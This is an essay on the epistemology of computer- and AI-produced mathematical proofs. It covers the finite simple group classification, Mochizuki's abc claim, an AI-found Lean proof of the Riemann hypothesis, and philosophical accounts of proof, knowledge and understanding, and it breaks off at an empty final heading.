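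The hard part was to prove that the list had no omissions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. They shared a strategy, which Richard Brauer had emphasized in 1954, of concentrating on involutions. An involution is a symmetry that cancels itself out when you apply it twice. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group contains an involution, except the cyclic ones, which were already well understood. Mathematicians could then study the symmetries that commute with an involution and use them to identify the group.

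Group theorists announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but they had not finished the case of the "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. For about 20 years, mathematicians relied on a theorem whose proof was missing a substantial part. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese account of Axiom's work, says that no one had ever read the whole proof.

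Computers began to check the classification in earnest in 2026. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team led from Tsinghua University had formalized four of the main theorems by August, in about 994,000 lines. One was Feit and Thompson's theorem, which had taken 15 people six years to formalize the first time. In October Axiom released a formal proof of the entire classification. Its AI agents had written 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

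The agents followed the published proof but had to make 34 noteworthy departures from it. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. As 虎嗅网 explains, a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof was false, and the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to repair the argument by proving a new theorem based on ideas Solomon had published in 1976. The list of simple groups did not change. The false claim had been in the literature for 40 years, which is a good reason not to assume that a long human proof is safer than one from a machine.

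The explanation of the classification of finite simple groups is divided among specialists, who can describe the strategy and teach particular parts. Lyons, Solomon and others have so far published ten volumes of a more unified proof. This understanding can be lost. Aschbacher is now 82 and Lyons is 81, and when they can no longer answer students' questions, students won't be able to get those answers from a formal proof.

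### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians came to accept the theorem in all of these cases, but most have not accepted Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c, where a and b have no common factor. It relates c to d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 5 + 7 = 12, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare, meaning that for any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many triples have a c larger than d raised to that power.

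In August 2012, Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four long papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Few people could follow them. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, written that November, O'Neil (2012) said that an argument is not a proof until its author can convince other mathematicians, and that the author is responsible for convincing them.

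In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the papers with Mochizuki. They concluded that the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory. His own institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020, but most experts did not change their minds. Kirti Joshi has since tried to rebuild the theory on different foundations. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, agrees with Mochizuki that there is a real theory, but finds that Mochizuki's papers lack a way to produce the many distinct structures it needs.

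The dispute has also affected people who took no part in it. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes mathematicians who are trying to make anabelian geometry, the field from which IUT grew, known for more than the dispute.

By 2026 Mochizuki had turned to Lean. His April progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), describes a vicious circle in which people won't spend years studying the theory unless they are confident it is correct, and can't become confident without studying it. He hopes a formal proof would break the circle, which is a sensible use for one, whatever the merits of his theory. But the work was still in an early, "skeletal" part of the first of five stages, and the code was not ready for release.

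The first stage covers the disputed step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Even a complete formal proof of that step would not establish the abc conjecture, because it would take Theorem 3.11 as given. Critics could reasonably ask whether the formal version of Theorem 3.11 matched the one Mochizuki's papers prove, or whether it already contained the disputed point. The second stage is the proof of Theorem 3.11, which Mochizuki regards as the part that really matters. As of that report, the conjecture had neither a certificate nor a proof most experts accepted.

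### How the 2026 proofs differ

Neither the CM Hodge proof nor Mochizuki's has a certificate, and few people, if any, can vouch for the whole of either argument. But specialists have had years to examine Mochizuki's proof and only weeks to examine the CM proof, so their silence about the CM proof doesn't yet mean much.

The RH proof is in a much better position, because mathematicians can trust it without understanding it. In that respect it resembles the four colour theorem after Gonthier. The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how well people understand the theorem. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long as the RH proof, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) points out that it follows a 1995 account of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Axiom's proof of the classification is more than twice as long as the RH proof and also follows arguments that people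 wrote.

Who found the argument matters more. Appel and Haken knew why they wanted a list of configurations before the computer tested any of them. Hales knew what his linear programs had to show, and Heule and colleagues chose how to divide their problem into cases. Any of them could have explained the plan for why the theorem was true and identified the part that only the computer had worked through.

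ITmedia NEWS's *Anthropicの数学者、「Claude」と共同で「リーマン予想」を証明したと主張 Leanコミュニティが「正しい」と認定* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. The AI supplied much of the argument as well as the detail, so other mathematicians have to recover the plan from the proof. This is why Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, could ask whether anyone will ever understand the proof. Nobody needed to ask that about the plan behind the four colour theorem.

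Formal checks settled the doubts about the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture but did not lead to a simpler explanation of either, which gives some reason for pessimism. But the unread part of those proofs was mostly casework, and a mathematician who read all of it would probably have learned little. The unread part of the RH proof may contain new ideas about the zeta function, so mathematicians lose more by not understanding it and have a much better reason to try.

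## Can anyone know a theorem without understanding its proof?

Mathematicians trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH), although nobody can yet explain it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such trust counts as mathematical knowledge. Much of the argument concerns a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone. You can work out that the product of two odd numbers is odd just by thinking, but you need a thermometer to find out how cold it is outside. People usually count mathematics as a priori, but it is less clear whether a theorem is known a priori by someone who believes it only because a computer accepted the proof.

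### Tymoczko's argument

Thomas Tymoczko raised the problem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Tymoczko began with three traditional features of proofs: they are convincing, people can survey them, and they can be formalized. He granted that the four colour proof was convincing and could be formalized. But nobody could survey it, because checking the computer's part by hand would take more than a lifetime.

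Mathematicians who accepted the theorem therefore needed another premise. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) states it as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims". This is a claim about equipment, and people learn from experience whether equipment is reliable. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment. In his view, the four colour theorem was the first theorem that people knew a posteriori, meaning partly from experience, and anyone who said it had a proof was using "proof" in a new sense. He also thought that, because experiments can go wrong, mathematicians would have to stop claiming more certainty than any natural science can have.

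The argument seems to apply even more strongly to RH. Reading its 17 million lines of Lean at one line a minute, for eight hours every day, would take about 97 years.

Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking every step. They borrow Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check the steps, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why those steps are enough. Appel and Haken had a global view of their proof, since they could explain why a suitable list of configurations would settle the question. Nobody yet has such a view of the RH proof. This is a loss, but it doesn't make RH any more experimental than the four colour theorem. Tymoczko's conclusion about experiments depends on the steps left to a machine, and both proofs have far too many of those for a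 person to check.

### Is surveying part of the proof?

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that is too hard for you to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently if the computer uses the same methods. The risk of a mistake is a reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but it doesn't make it a different kind of proof.

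In *The Crucial Role of Proof*, Womack (1993) defended a similar view, which separates whether something is a proof from whether anyone can recognize it as one. Womack added that the ideals of formality and surveyability often conflict. The RH proof is an extreme example, since it is completely formal and far too long for a person to take in.

Teller's reply works well against the claim that "proof" has changed its meaning, but it has much less bearing on knowledge. Even if the file Alpöge published is a proof in the fullest sense, a mathematician can currently find that out only by running a program or trusting someone who has.

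According to Secco and Pereira, the logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know such theorems only a posteriori, but he pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker went further and argued that calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it, so the four colour proof had introduced nothing new. Someone who adds up a long column of figures twice to check the total, for example, is relying on experience of how often people make mistakes.

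Even if these philosophers are right, running a proof checker is very different from collecting numerical evidence. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, noted that extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. The machine might malfunction in either case, but even a flawless calculation leaves infinitely many zeros untested, while a proof covers them all.

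### Relying on a computer as you rely on memory

Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998, which Duede and Davey adopt. Suppose that halfway through a proof you need a lemma, a smaller result, and you remember proving it on a whiteboard that morning, so you carry on. You have relied on your memory, but you didn't need to test it first, and you haven't done an experiment on your brain. Your theorem follows from the lemma, not from a fact about what you remember. Otherwise, as Duede and Davey remark, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories.

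Burge called memory a resource for reason and held that people may trust such resources unless they have grounds for doubt. He took a similar view of testimony from other people. A thermometer is different, because it supplies new information about the world and does not help you reason.

Appel and Haken's program is like memory on this account. Appel and Haken knew exactly what it was doing, and could in principle have said at any moment which configuration it was testing and how. It carried out their own reasoning faster than they could. They therefore had a priori grounds for accepting the result, though they would have lost those grounds if they had discovered a fault in the machine. They had to test the program beforehand, but Duede and Davey argue that the tests only showed that it could do Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, and did not become a premise in the proof.

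Trusting a computer is only partly comparable to trusting memory. People have little choice but to trust their memory, because they can't reason for long without it and any test of it would itself require remembering things. They can do mathematics without a computer, so it is less obvious that they may trust one by default. The philosophical dispute has continued, and *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* argues that a related defence by Mark McEvoy fails.

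The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 tests Burge's view. Two kernels accepted it, so someone who ran both and knew of no bugs would have had a priori grounds, on Burge's account, for accepting an invalid argument. This is a minor objection, because he never said that such grounds were infallible, and people misremember lemmas too. The harder problem is that once mathematicians knew kernels could fail, they had a reason for doubt, and trusting kernels by default was no longer enough.

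They answered that doubt partly empirically, by running different kernels on different machines, and partly mathematically, by proving that one checker could not accept a false theorem. Prawitz's position fits this mixture best. People's knowledge of RH depends partly on experience, but it is still more secure than their knowledge of many theorems checked entirely by hand.

### Knowledge from an opaque AI

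Appel and Haken understood their program, but nobody has that kind of understanding of how Claude produces a proof. Duede and Davey discussed this difference more than two years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Duede and Davey ask the reader to imagine a neural network, a program that learns from examples, trained to judge whether four colours are enough for a given graph. It has never made a mistake in testing. A mathematician gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and it approves them all. This is good evidence for the four colour theorem, but nobody can say what method the network used. They conclude that it provides only inductive support, the kind that comes from a good record. They compare it with Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. You might reasonably believe the genius after a long run of successes, but in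 their view you would not have mathematical knowledge.

An opaque system can still lead to knowledge if people can check what it produces. One example is the cap set problem. In eight dimensions, the problem is to find the largest collection of points, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. Researchers used a language model to write programs that searched for such collections, and one program found a collection of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Nobody needed to know how the model had produced the program, because mathematicians could verify the 512 points themselves.

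Duede and Davey then consider a proof that is too long for any person to check. They propose having the AI store the proof in a formal language and running a separate checker on it. The checker must be transparent, even if the AI is completely opaque. At any point, someone who understands the checker should be able to say, for example, that it is now checking inference 15,435 and confirming that B follows from A and "if A then B". If the checker finds no errors, people know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true. They know this even if nobody ever grasps how the AI found the proof.

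This is almost exactly what happened with RH, where Claude is the opaque part and the kernels are the transparent part. Claude also wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, but that doesn't affect the argument, which requires people to be able to follow what the checker does, not to have written it.

Someone who has studied a kernel and run it on the proof is in the position that Duede and Davey describe, but most mathematicians are not. A number theorist who has only read the announcement is relying on other people. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib organizations as having "full confidence" in the result. For most mathematicians, that assurance, or one like it, is the reason to believe the theorem.

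A formal statement can also differ from the theorem that people have in mind. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about prime numbers. The definition of "prime" was wrong and no number satisfied it, so the formal theorem was true only because there were no primes for it to apply to.

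People find such mistakes by testing a definition on many examples, a process DeDeo and Duede call quasi-empirical. The tests make people more confident in the definition but never amount to a proof. This limits the earlier argument, because someone can know a priori that a formal sentence has a proof without yet knowing the theorem a priori. The limit matters little for RH but would matter much more for the Hodge conjecture, which is far harder to state in Lean.

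### Proofs that require no trust in the author

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, asks what a community of mathematicians, rather than one person, needs from a proof. He starts from the philosopher Don Fallis's puzzle about why mathematicians accept enormous proofs that almost certainly contain errors but reject some arguments that are much less likely to be wrong.

The Miller–Rabin test, for example, is a fast way to check whether a large number n is prime. You pick a smaller number at random and do a short calculation with it, which n either passes or fails. A prime always passes, but a number that isn't prime fails for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers. The chance that it would pass with 20 random picks is therefore less than one in a trillion. Few long papers are that reliable, yet mathematicians do not count the test as a proof that n is prime.

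Easwaran's explanation is that the argument does not transfer from its author to a reader. The author knows that she picked the 20 numbers at random. A reader sees only a list of numbers, which a dishonest author could have chosen because they raise no alarm, so the reader has to trust her. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced just by considering the steps, without knowing how the author found them. When proofs are transferable, the evidence is public, and mathematicians can find old mistakes without deferring to anyone's authority.

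Other scholars dispute the explanation. Jackson (2009) argues in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that these random tests transfer too, on any suitable definition. Fallis replies in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability cannot explain why mathematicians completely reject such arguments. Neither objection bears much on RH, because checking a Lean proof involves no random choices. Transferability may still be desirable, even if it does not explain that rejection.

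A Lean file largely removes the need to trust the author. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading and checking all the Lean proofs from OpenAI's October release, and admits to not having understood any of them. McBurnett didn't have to take OpenAI's word that the proofs were correct. Anyone who doubts Alpöge or Claude can likewise run the RH proof through a kernel, and anyone who distrusts the existing kernels can write a new one.

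*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) warns that a formal proof may depend on a particular version of a library, or on a software environment that others can't easily reproduce. This was not a serious obstacle for RH, since dozens of people reproduced the setup within a day.

But Easwaran also wanted the expert to be convinced by considering the steps, and someone who reruns the RH proof considers hardly any of them. Easwaran thought that computer proofs were transferable in principle but close to the borderline, and he gave a good reason for counting them as transferable. Rerunning a proof differs from repeating a chemical experiment because the steps in between are inferences, and you can inspect any part of them. The RH proof therefore gives an expert a way to become convinced without trusting its author, but in practice the expert is convinced by the checker rather than the argument.

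### Papers that mathematicians cite without reading

Mathematicians can't reasonably be expected to consider every step of every proof they rely on. Easwaran describes an analyst who learns that a side claim in her work is equivalent to a large-cardinal axiom, a strong assumption about infinite sets. She stops trying to prove it because set theorists have told her that the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle such assumptions, though she hasn't worked through their proof. She would want to check everything in the central parts of her own research, but she can't do that for all of mathematics.

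Trust in a checker seems quite reasonable compared with this ordinary trust. A false claim about finite simple groups stayed in the literature for 40 years until a formal check exposed it. The analyst learns from the set theorists only that their result holds, and she can learn the same about RH from a checker's kernel, probably with less risk of error.

The people who assure her that the result is correct can usually explain it, and she could learn the proof from them if she needed to. But for now, the assurance about RH comes from a program, and nobody can teach the proof.

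This affects people's grounds for trust as well as their understanding. When experts find a mistake in a proof they understand, they can often judge how much damage it does and repair it, as Lyons and Solomon helped to do for the classification of finite simple groups. If someone found that the RH proof depended on a bug, nobody could tell at first whether the rest of the argument still held. The independent checks make such a bug very unlikely, but understanding the proof would give further protection that the certificate does not.

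### What counts as a proof?

Someone can agree with all of this and still refuse to call the Lean file a proof. Whether that refusal is reasonable depends on the definition of "proof".

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) gives the formal definition of a proof, which he attributes to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements. Each one must be either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". The theorem is the last statement on the list. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the list, or even to read it. Lean uses a different logical system, but the idea is the same, so by this standard the file that the kernels accepted is a proof of RH.

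Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, compares this with the definition of a computable function. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made that idea precise at about the same time, and their definition does not mention understanding either. A neural network can tell cats from dogs or beat a chess grandmaster by multiplying huge tables of numbers, and people still call it a program even though no human can look at those numbers and explain how it works.

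The meaning of "proof" could change as the meaning of "program" did, but the comparison doesn't show that it should. An opaque program is good enough for someone who wants to win at chess, as long as it wins, but someone who wants a proof may want more than a guarantee that the theorem is true. Mathematicians also never really followed the formal definition in practice. Nesterov calls the old boast that mathematical proof is absolute "merely a convenient lie", and he knows of nobody who has submitted an article with proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system.

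In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a more realistic account of how mathematicians use the word "proved". He says that calling a theorem proved means roughly that people agree all the ideas are now in place for a formal proof that a machine could verify. A machine has verified the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people don't yet share the ideas behind it.

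In December 2026 Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to justify belief in a theorem. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the main ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could then understand those ideas, discuss them and build on them. The proof gave them a reason to believe the theorem that didn't depend on anyone's word, because in principle each of them could check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many people regard formal proofs as the gold standard, but they suggest that the flood of AI-written ones may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

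This is a good description of how proofs have worked, but it doesn't show that a belief needs an intelligible proof to be justified. For centuries, people could check a proof only by understanding it. Proof assistants can now check proofs that nobody understands. Duede's earlier paper with Davey explains how a proof that no human can survey may still give people a priori knowledge. De Toffoli and Duede can consistently say that justification used to require intelligible proofs, or that mathematicians should want them now. The claim that justification still requires them would be very hard to reconcile with the earlier paper.

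A strict version of the requirement would also exclude too much, including the classification of finite simple groups and the four colour theorem. A defender could answer that specialists understand the proof of the classification between them, and that people understand the plan of the four colour proof. No one yet understands the proof of RH in either way, so the requirement does mark a real difference between the cases, even if it is not a difference in how well justified the theorems are.

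### The word "proof" and the grounds for belief

DeDeo and Duede offer a way to separate the two disputes. A formal proof can show that a theorem is true or that a particular human argument for it is correct, and the second is much harder. They illustrate this with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N were the largest prime. Multiplying all the numbers from 1 to N and adding 1 gives a result that no number from 2 to N divides. The faulty step is to conclude that this result must be a prime larger than N. If N is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 times 11. Lean contains a correct proof that there is no largest prime, but that proof doesn't make the faulty argument correct.

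The same problem arises when an AI company publishes a written argument alongside Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that the written argument could be wrong even if the Lean proof is correct, unless someone makes sure that the two match. The theorem would still be proved, but readers of the written version would learn the wrong reason for it. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written version of the RH proof, so the check establishes only that RH is true.

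The dispute over whether to call his file a proof is therefore mostly about the word. The file counts as a proof under Nesterov's formal definition but not under De Toffoli and Duede's requirements, yet both sides can agree on what it contains, whether the kernels accepted it, and how little people understand it. Tymoczko, Burge and Prawitz disagree about something more substantial, the kind of grounds a computer can give for believing a theorem, but none of their positions implies that people should doubt RH. Someone who has read the formal statement and has good reason to trust the checkers knows that RH is true, by any ordinary standard. A mathematician can use the theorem without settling the harder question of whether to call that knowledge a priori.

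Dongryul Kim has the opposite problem with OpenAI's proof of the CM Hodge case. The manuscript is an ordinary one, and if it is correct, hardly anyone will object to calling it a proof. Kim lacks the justification. Until a specialist works through the argument or a kernel verifies a formal version, his main reason to believe it is OpenAI's record with the other manuscripts. That record may be good enough to bet on, but it is the kind of reason that Burge's obscure genius would give him, and he cannot yet say that he knows the theorem.

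## What does understanding a proof add to knowing that it is correct?

Even with a certificate for the CM Hodge proof, Dongryul Kim would lack an explanation. A domino puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 shows what Kim would be missing.

### Two solutions to one puzzle

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them if each domino covers two neighbouring squares?

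A computer can answer this by trying every possibility. The program finds the first empty square, reading left to right and top to bottom, and covers it with a domino that extends either right or down. It then does the same with the next empty square, and whenever neither position works, it goes back to its last choice and tries the alternative. Eventually it runs out of alternatives without having covered the board, which proves that no covering exists.

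The other solution uses the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour, so they can't cover this board.

Both arguments prove that the puzzle has no solution, but the second also proves this for every board with an even side length and every pair of missing squares of the same colour. An ordinary chessboard has 992 such pairs. The search program would have to check them one at a time, or perhaps a few at a time using symmetry, and then start again on the next size of board.

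The colouring argument also raises the new question of what happens if the missing squares have different colours. Ralph Gomory showed that dominoes can then always cover the rest. His proof uses a closed path that visits every square once, always moving to a neighbouring square. The colours alternate along the path, so removing one square of each colour leaves only stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes laid end to end can cover.

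When more squares are missing, a board can have equal numbers of each colour and still be impossible to cover. If you remove both neighbours of a corner, and two squares of the corner's colour from elsewhere, the colours balance but no domino can cover the corner. This won't surprise someone who understands the colouring argument, because the argument shows only that a covering needs equal numbers of each colour.

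### What makes a proof explanatory

In 1978, the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property, one that distinguishes something in the theorem from similar things. The proof should stop working if you replace that thing with one that lacks the property. If you vary it in other ways, you should be able to adapt the proof to get related theorems.

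The colouring argument is a good example. It depends on the missing squares having the same colour. If you replace one of them with a square of the other colour, the argument fails, as it should, because a covering now exists. If you change the size of the board or move the missing squares but keep their colours the same, you get a family of theorems.

A different proof, by Shmuel Winograd, is harder for Steiner. Suppose dominoes did cover the board. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must also extend into the third row, and so on down the board. An odd number of dominoes crosses each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same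 reasoning with columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board's 62 squares takes 31 dominoes, which is an odd number.

Winograd's proof also depends on where the missing squares are, and with some extra work it covers every pair of missing squares of the same colour. It does about as well on Steiner's tests as the colouring argument, yet many readers would find it less illuminating. Steiner's tests seem better at measuring how far a proof can be extended than how clearly it shows why the theorem is true.

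Philip Kitcher looked for explanation in the whole body of knowledge rather than in a single proof. On his account, an argument explains its conclusion if it follows one of a few patterns that together yield many results. The chessboard argument follows such a pattern, in which one finds a colouring where every piece covers equal amounts of both colours, then shows that the region as a whole has unequal amounts.

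The same pattern solves a problem about bricks. Twenty-seven bricks measuring 1 × 2 × 4 have the same volume as a 6 × 6 × 6 box, but they can't fill it. If you divide the box into 27 cubes of side 2 and colour the cubes alternately black and white, there are 14 cubes of one colour and 13 of the other. A brick in the box always has half its volume in each colour, so the bricks could fill the box only if it had equal volumes of black and white.

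Kitcher's account also faces a difficulty, because trying every possibility is a pattern that works on any finite puzzle. Kitcher required his patterns to be strict about the steps they allow, but this doesn't rule out a search program, which fully meets the requirement. Explanation has since become one of the most widely discussed topics among analytic philosophers of mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice*.

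### Understanding as a set of abilities

Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher, points out in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that people also praise proofs for being simple, general or deep, and don't always put this in terms of explanation. He therefore begins with what people can do once they understand something.

One of his examples goes back to the Greek mathematician Diophantus, who noticed that 5 = 2² + 1², that 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is 4² + 7². In general, if you multiply two sums of two squares, you get another sum of two squares. School algebra is enough to prove this, because you can multiply out both sides of

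(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

and see that they match. You could check this in a minute and still have no idea how anyone thought of the right-hand side.

The second proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its conjugate, a − bi, gives a² + b², which is called the norm of a + bi. Since −i is also a square root of −1, any calculation with addition and multiplication stays correct if you replace i with −i throughout. The conjugate of a product is therefore the product of the conjugates, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which is the theorem. You no longer need to guess the right-hand side, because you can find it by multiplying. For example, 2 + i times 3 + 2i is 4 + 7i, which has norm 4² + 7².

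Someone who has read only the first proof can verify the formula, but reading the second also lets them derive it and try replacing i with a square root of −2 to get a similar theorem about numbers of the form a² + 2b². For Avigad, understanding consists of abilities like these. A person who understands a proof can justify its steps and also reconstruct it, adapt it to other problems, generalize it, and notice when someone has misapplied it.

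Some functions closely resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the critical line. A person who understood the RH proof could say which step fails for those functions. Knowing that the kernels accepted the proof doesn't give anyone that ability.

Avigad's account applies to students, communities of mathematicians and neural networks, so Claude might count as understanding its own proof. Even if it does, people would still have to acquire the abilities themselves before they could use them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, uses "understanding" only for human understanding and leaves open whether machines might have their own kind.

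### Grasping the plan

You can check every step of Winograd's proof and still wonder why anyone would count vertical dominoes. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, and don't feel that they have understood it while the steps seem "engendered by caprice".

Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, develop this into a definition: you understand a proof if you can rationally reconstruct the plan behind it. They picture a plan as a tree with the aim of proving the theorem at the top. That aim branches into smaller aims, which branch again until a single inference is enough to achieve each one.

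Their example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, it equals 2k for some whole number k, and the expression becomes 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, it equals 2k + 1, and the expression becomes 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both results are even. To understand this proof, you have to see how the main aim divides into an even case and an odd case, and how each case divides into steps. You also have to see why someone would choose that division, which is easy here because it is a standard method for statements about all whole numbers.

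Someone who only checks the proof takes the steps in order and doesn't need to know their purpose, while someone reconstructing the plan takes them in a different order. The last step, which combines the two cases, is part of the first decision. Winograd's counting also makes sense once you know he wanted to show that the number of dominoes would have to be even.

On this account, understanding can be partial, and you can say which part is missing. People understand the upper part of the tree for the four colour theorem and leave the lower branches to a computer. Nobody has yet explained even the upper part for RH. Hamami and Morris suggest measuring understanding by the share of the plan someone has reconstructed, perhaps giving more weight to the harder parts. The weights would matter a great deal for RH, because someone who grasped the top hundred aims of a proof with millions of steps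 would have reconstructed almost none of it by simple counting, but would know much of what other mathematicians want to learn.

Whether an AI had a plan in any human sense doesn't matter much. Hamami and Morris argue that readers can treat a proof as if someone had planned it, and can sometimes find a better plan than the author's. For example, later mathematicians could organize some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs in number theory using the idea of a group, which was not available when the proofs appeared.

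But a proof can have a plan that everyone understands and still explain very little. A shorter proof that n² + 3n is even starts by writing the expression as n(n + 3). Since n and n + 3 differ by an odd number, one of them must be even. This shows why the result holds, and the same argument works with any odd number in place of 3. The proof by cases is just as easy to follow, but it makes the theorem look a little like an accident of algebra. The domino search has an even simpler plan. Mathematicians might therefore reconstruct the whole plan of the RH proof and be disappointed by how little it explains.

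### Thurston's two fields

The geometer William Thurston gave the best-known defence of understanding in 1994, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. He compared people who measure progress in theorems to a beginner who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realizes the list isn't what they wanted.

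*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget the context of this essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example, so he was also defending himself. As part of his defence, he compared two fields in which he had worked.

The first was the theory of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. As a young mathematician, Thurston quickly proved several dramatic theorems about them, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised each other not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Thurston thought there was still more to discover, and he partly blamed his papers, which required background that few readers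 had. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

He worked differently in the second field, the study of three-dimensional spaces. His geometrization conjecture states, roughly, that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. Thurston proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds, but spent most of his effort teaching people how to think about the subject. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminars would spend weeks on a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, while for other parts the reverse was true. The field flourished, and other people found their own proofs of his theorem.

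Thurston expected that extending his own argument would not prove the full conjecture, and he was right. Grigori Perelman proved it in the early 2000s by building on Richard Hamilton's work on Ricci flow, which gradually smooths out a space. In the long run, Thurston's proof for Haken manifolds mattered less than the conjecture and the way of thinking that came with it.

The comparison is persuasive, but it rests on one person's memory of two fields that differed in other ways. It also doesn't quite match the case of RH, because Thurston understood his theorems about foliations. People left the field because they couldn't easily learn what he knew and expected him to prove the remaining theorems first. A proof that nobody understands might instead attract people, since they could still get credit for explaining it.

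Thurston acknowledged that certification has a use, since people sometimes need an accepted result they can quote and rely on without wanting to learn the proof. Mathematicians had used his own theorem this way almost immediately. But he believed that mathematics was reliable mainly because people thought critically about ideas, and he said formal proofs were out of reach for the time being. A proof assistant's kernel can now provide that reliability without the critical thinking, so the case for understanding depends more on the ideas themselves.

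Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but were not persuaded. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they wrote that Thurston was describing the level of understanding a teacher might want to instil in students. They thought he had drawn attention away from their main concerns, which were honest claims about what people had proved and a written record of the proofs.

### Rav's oracle

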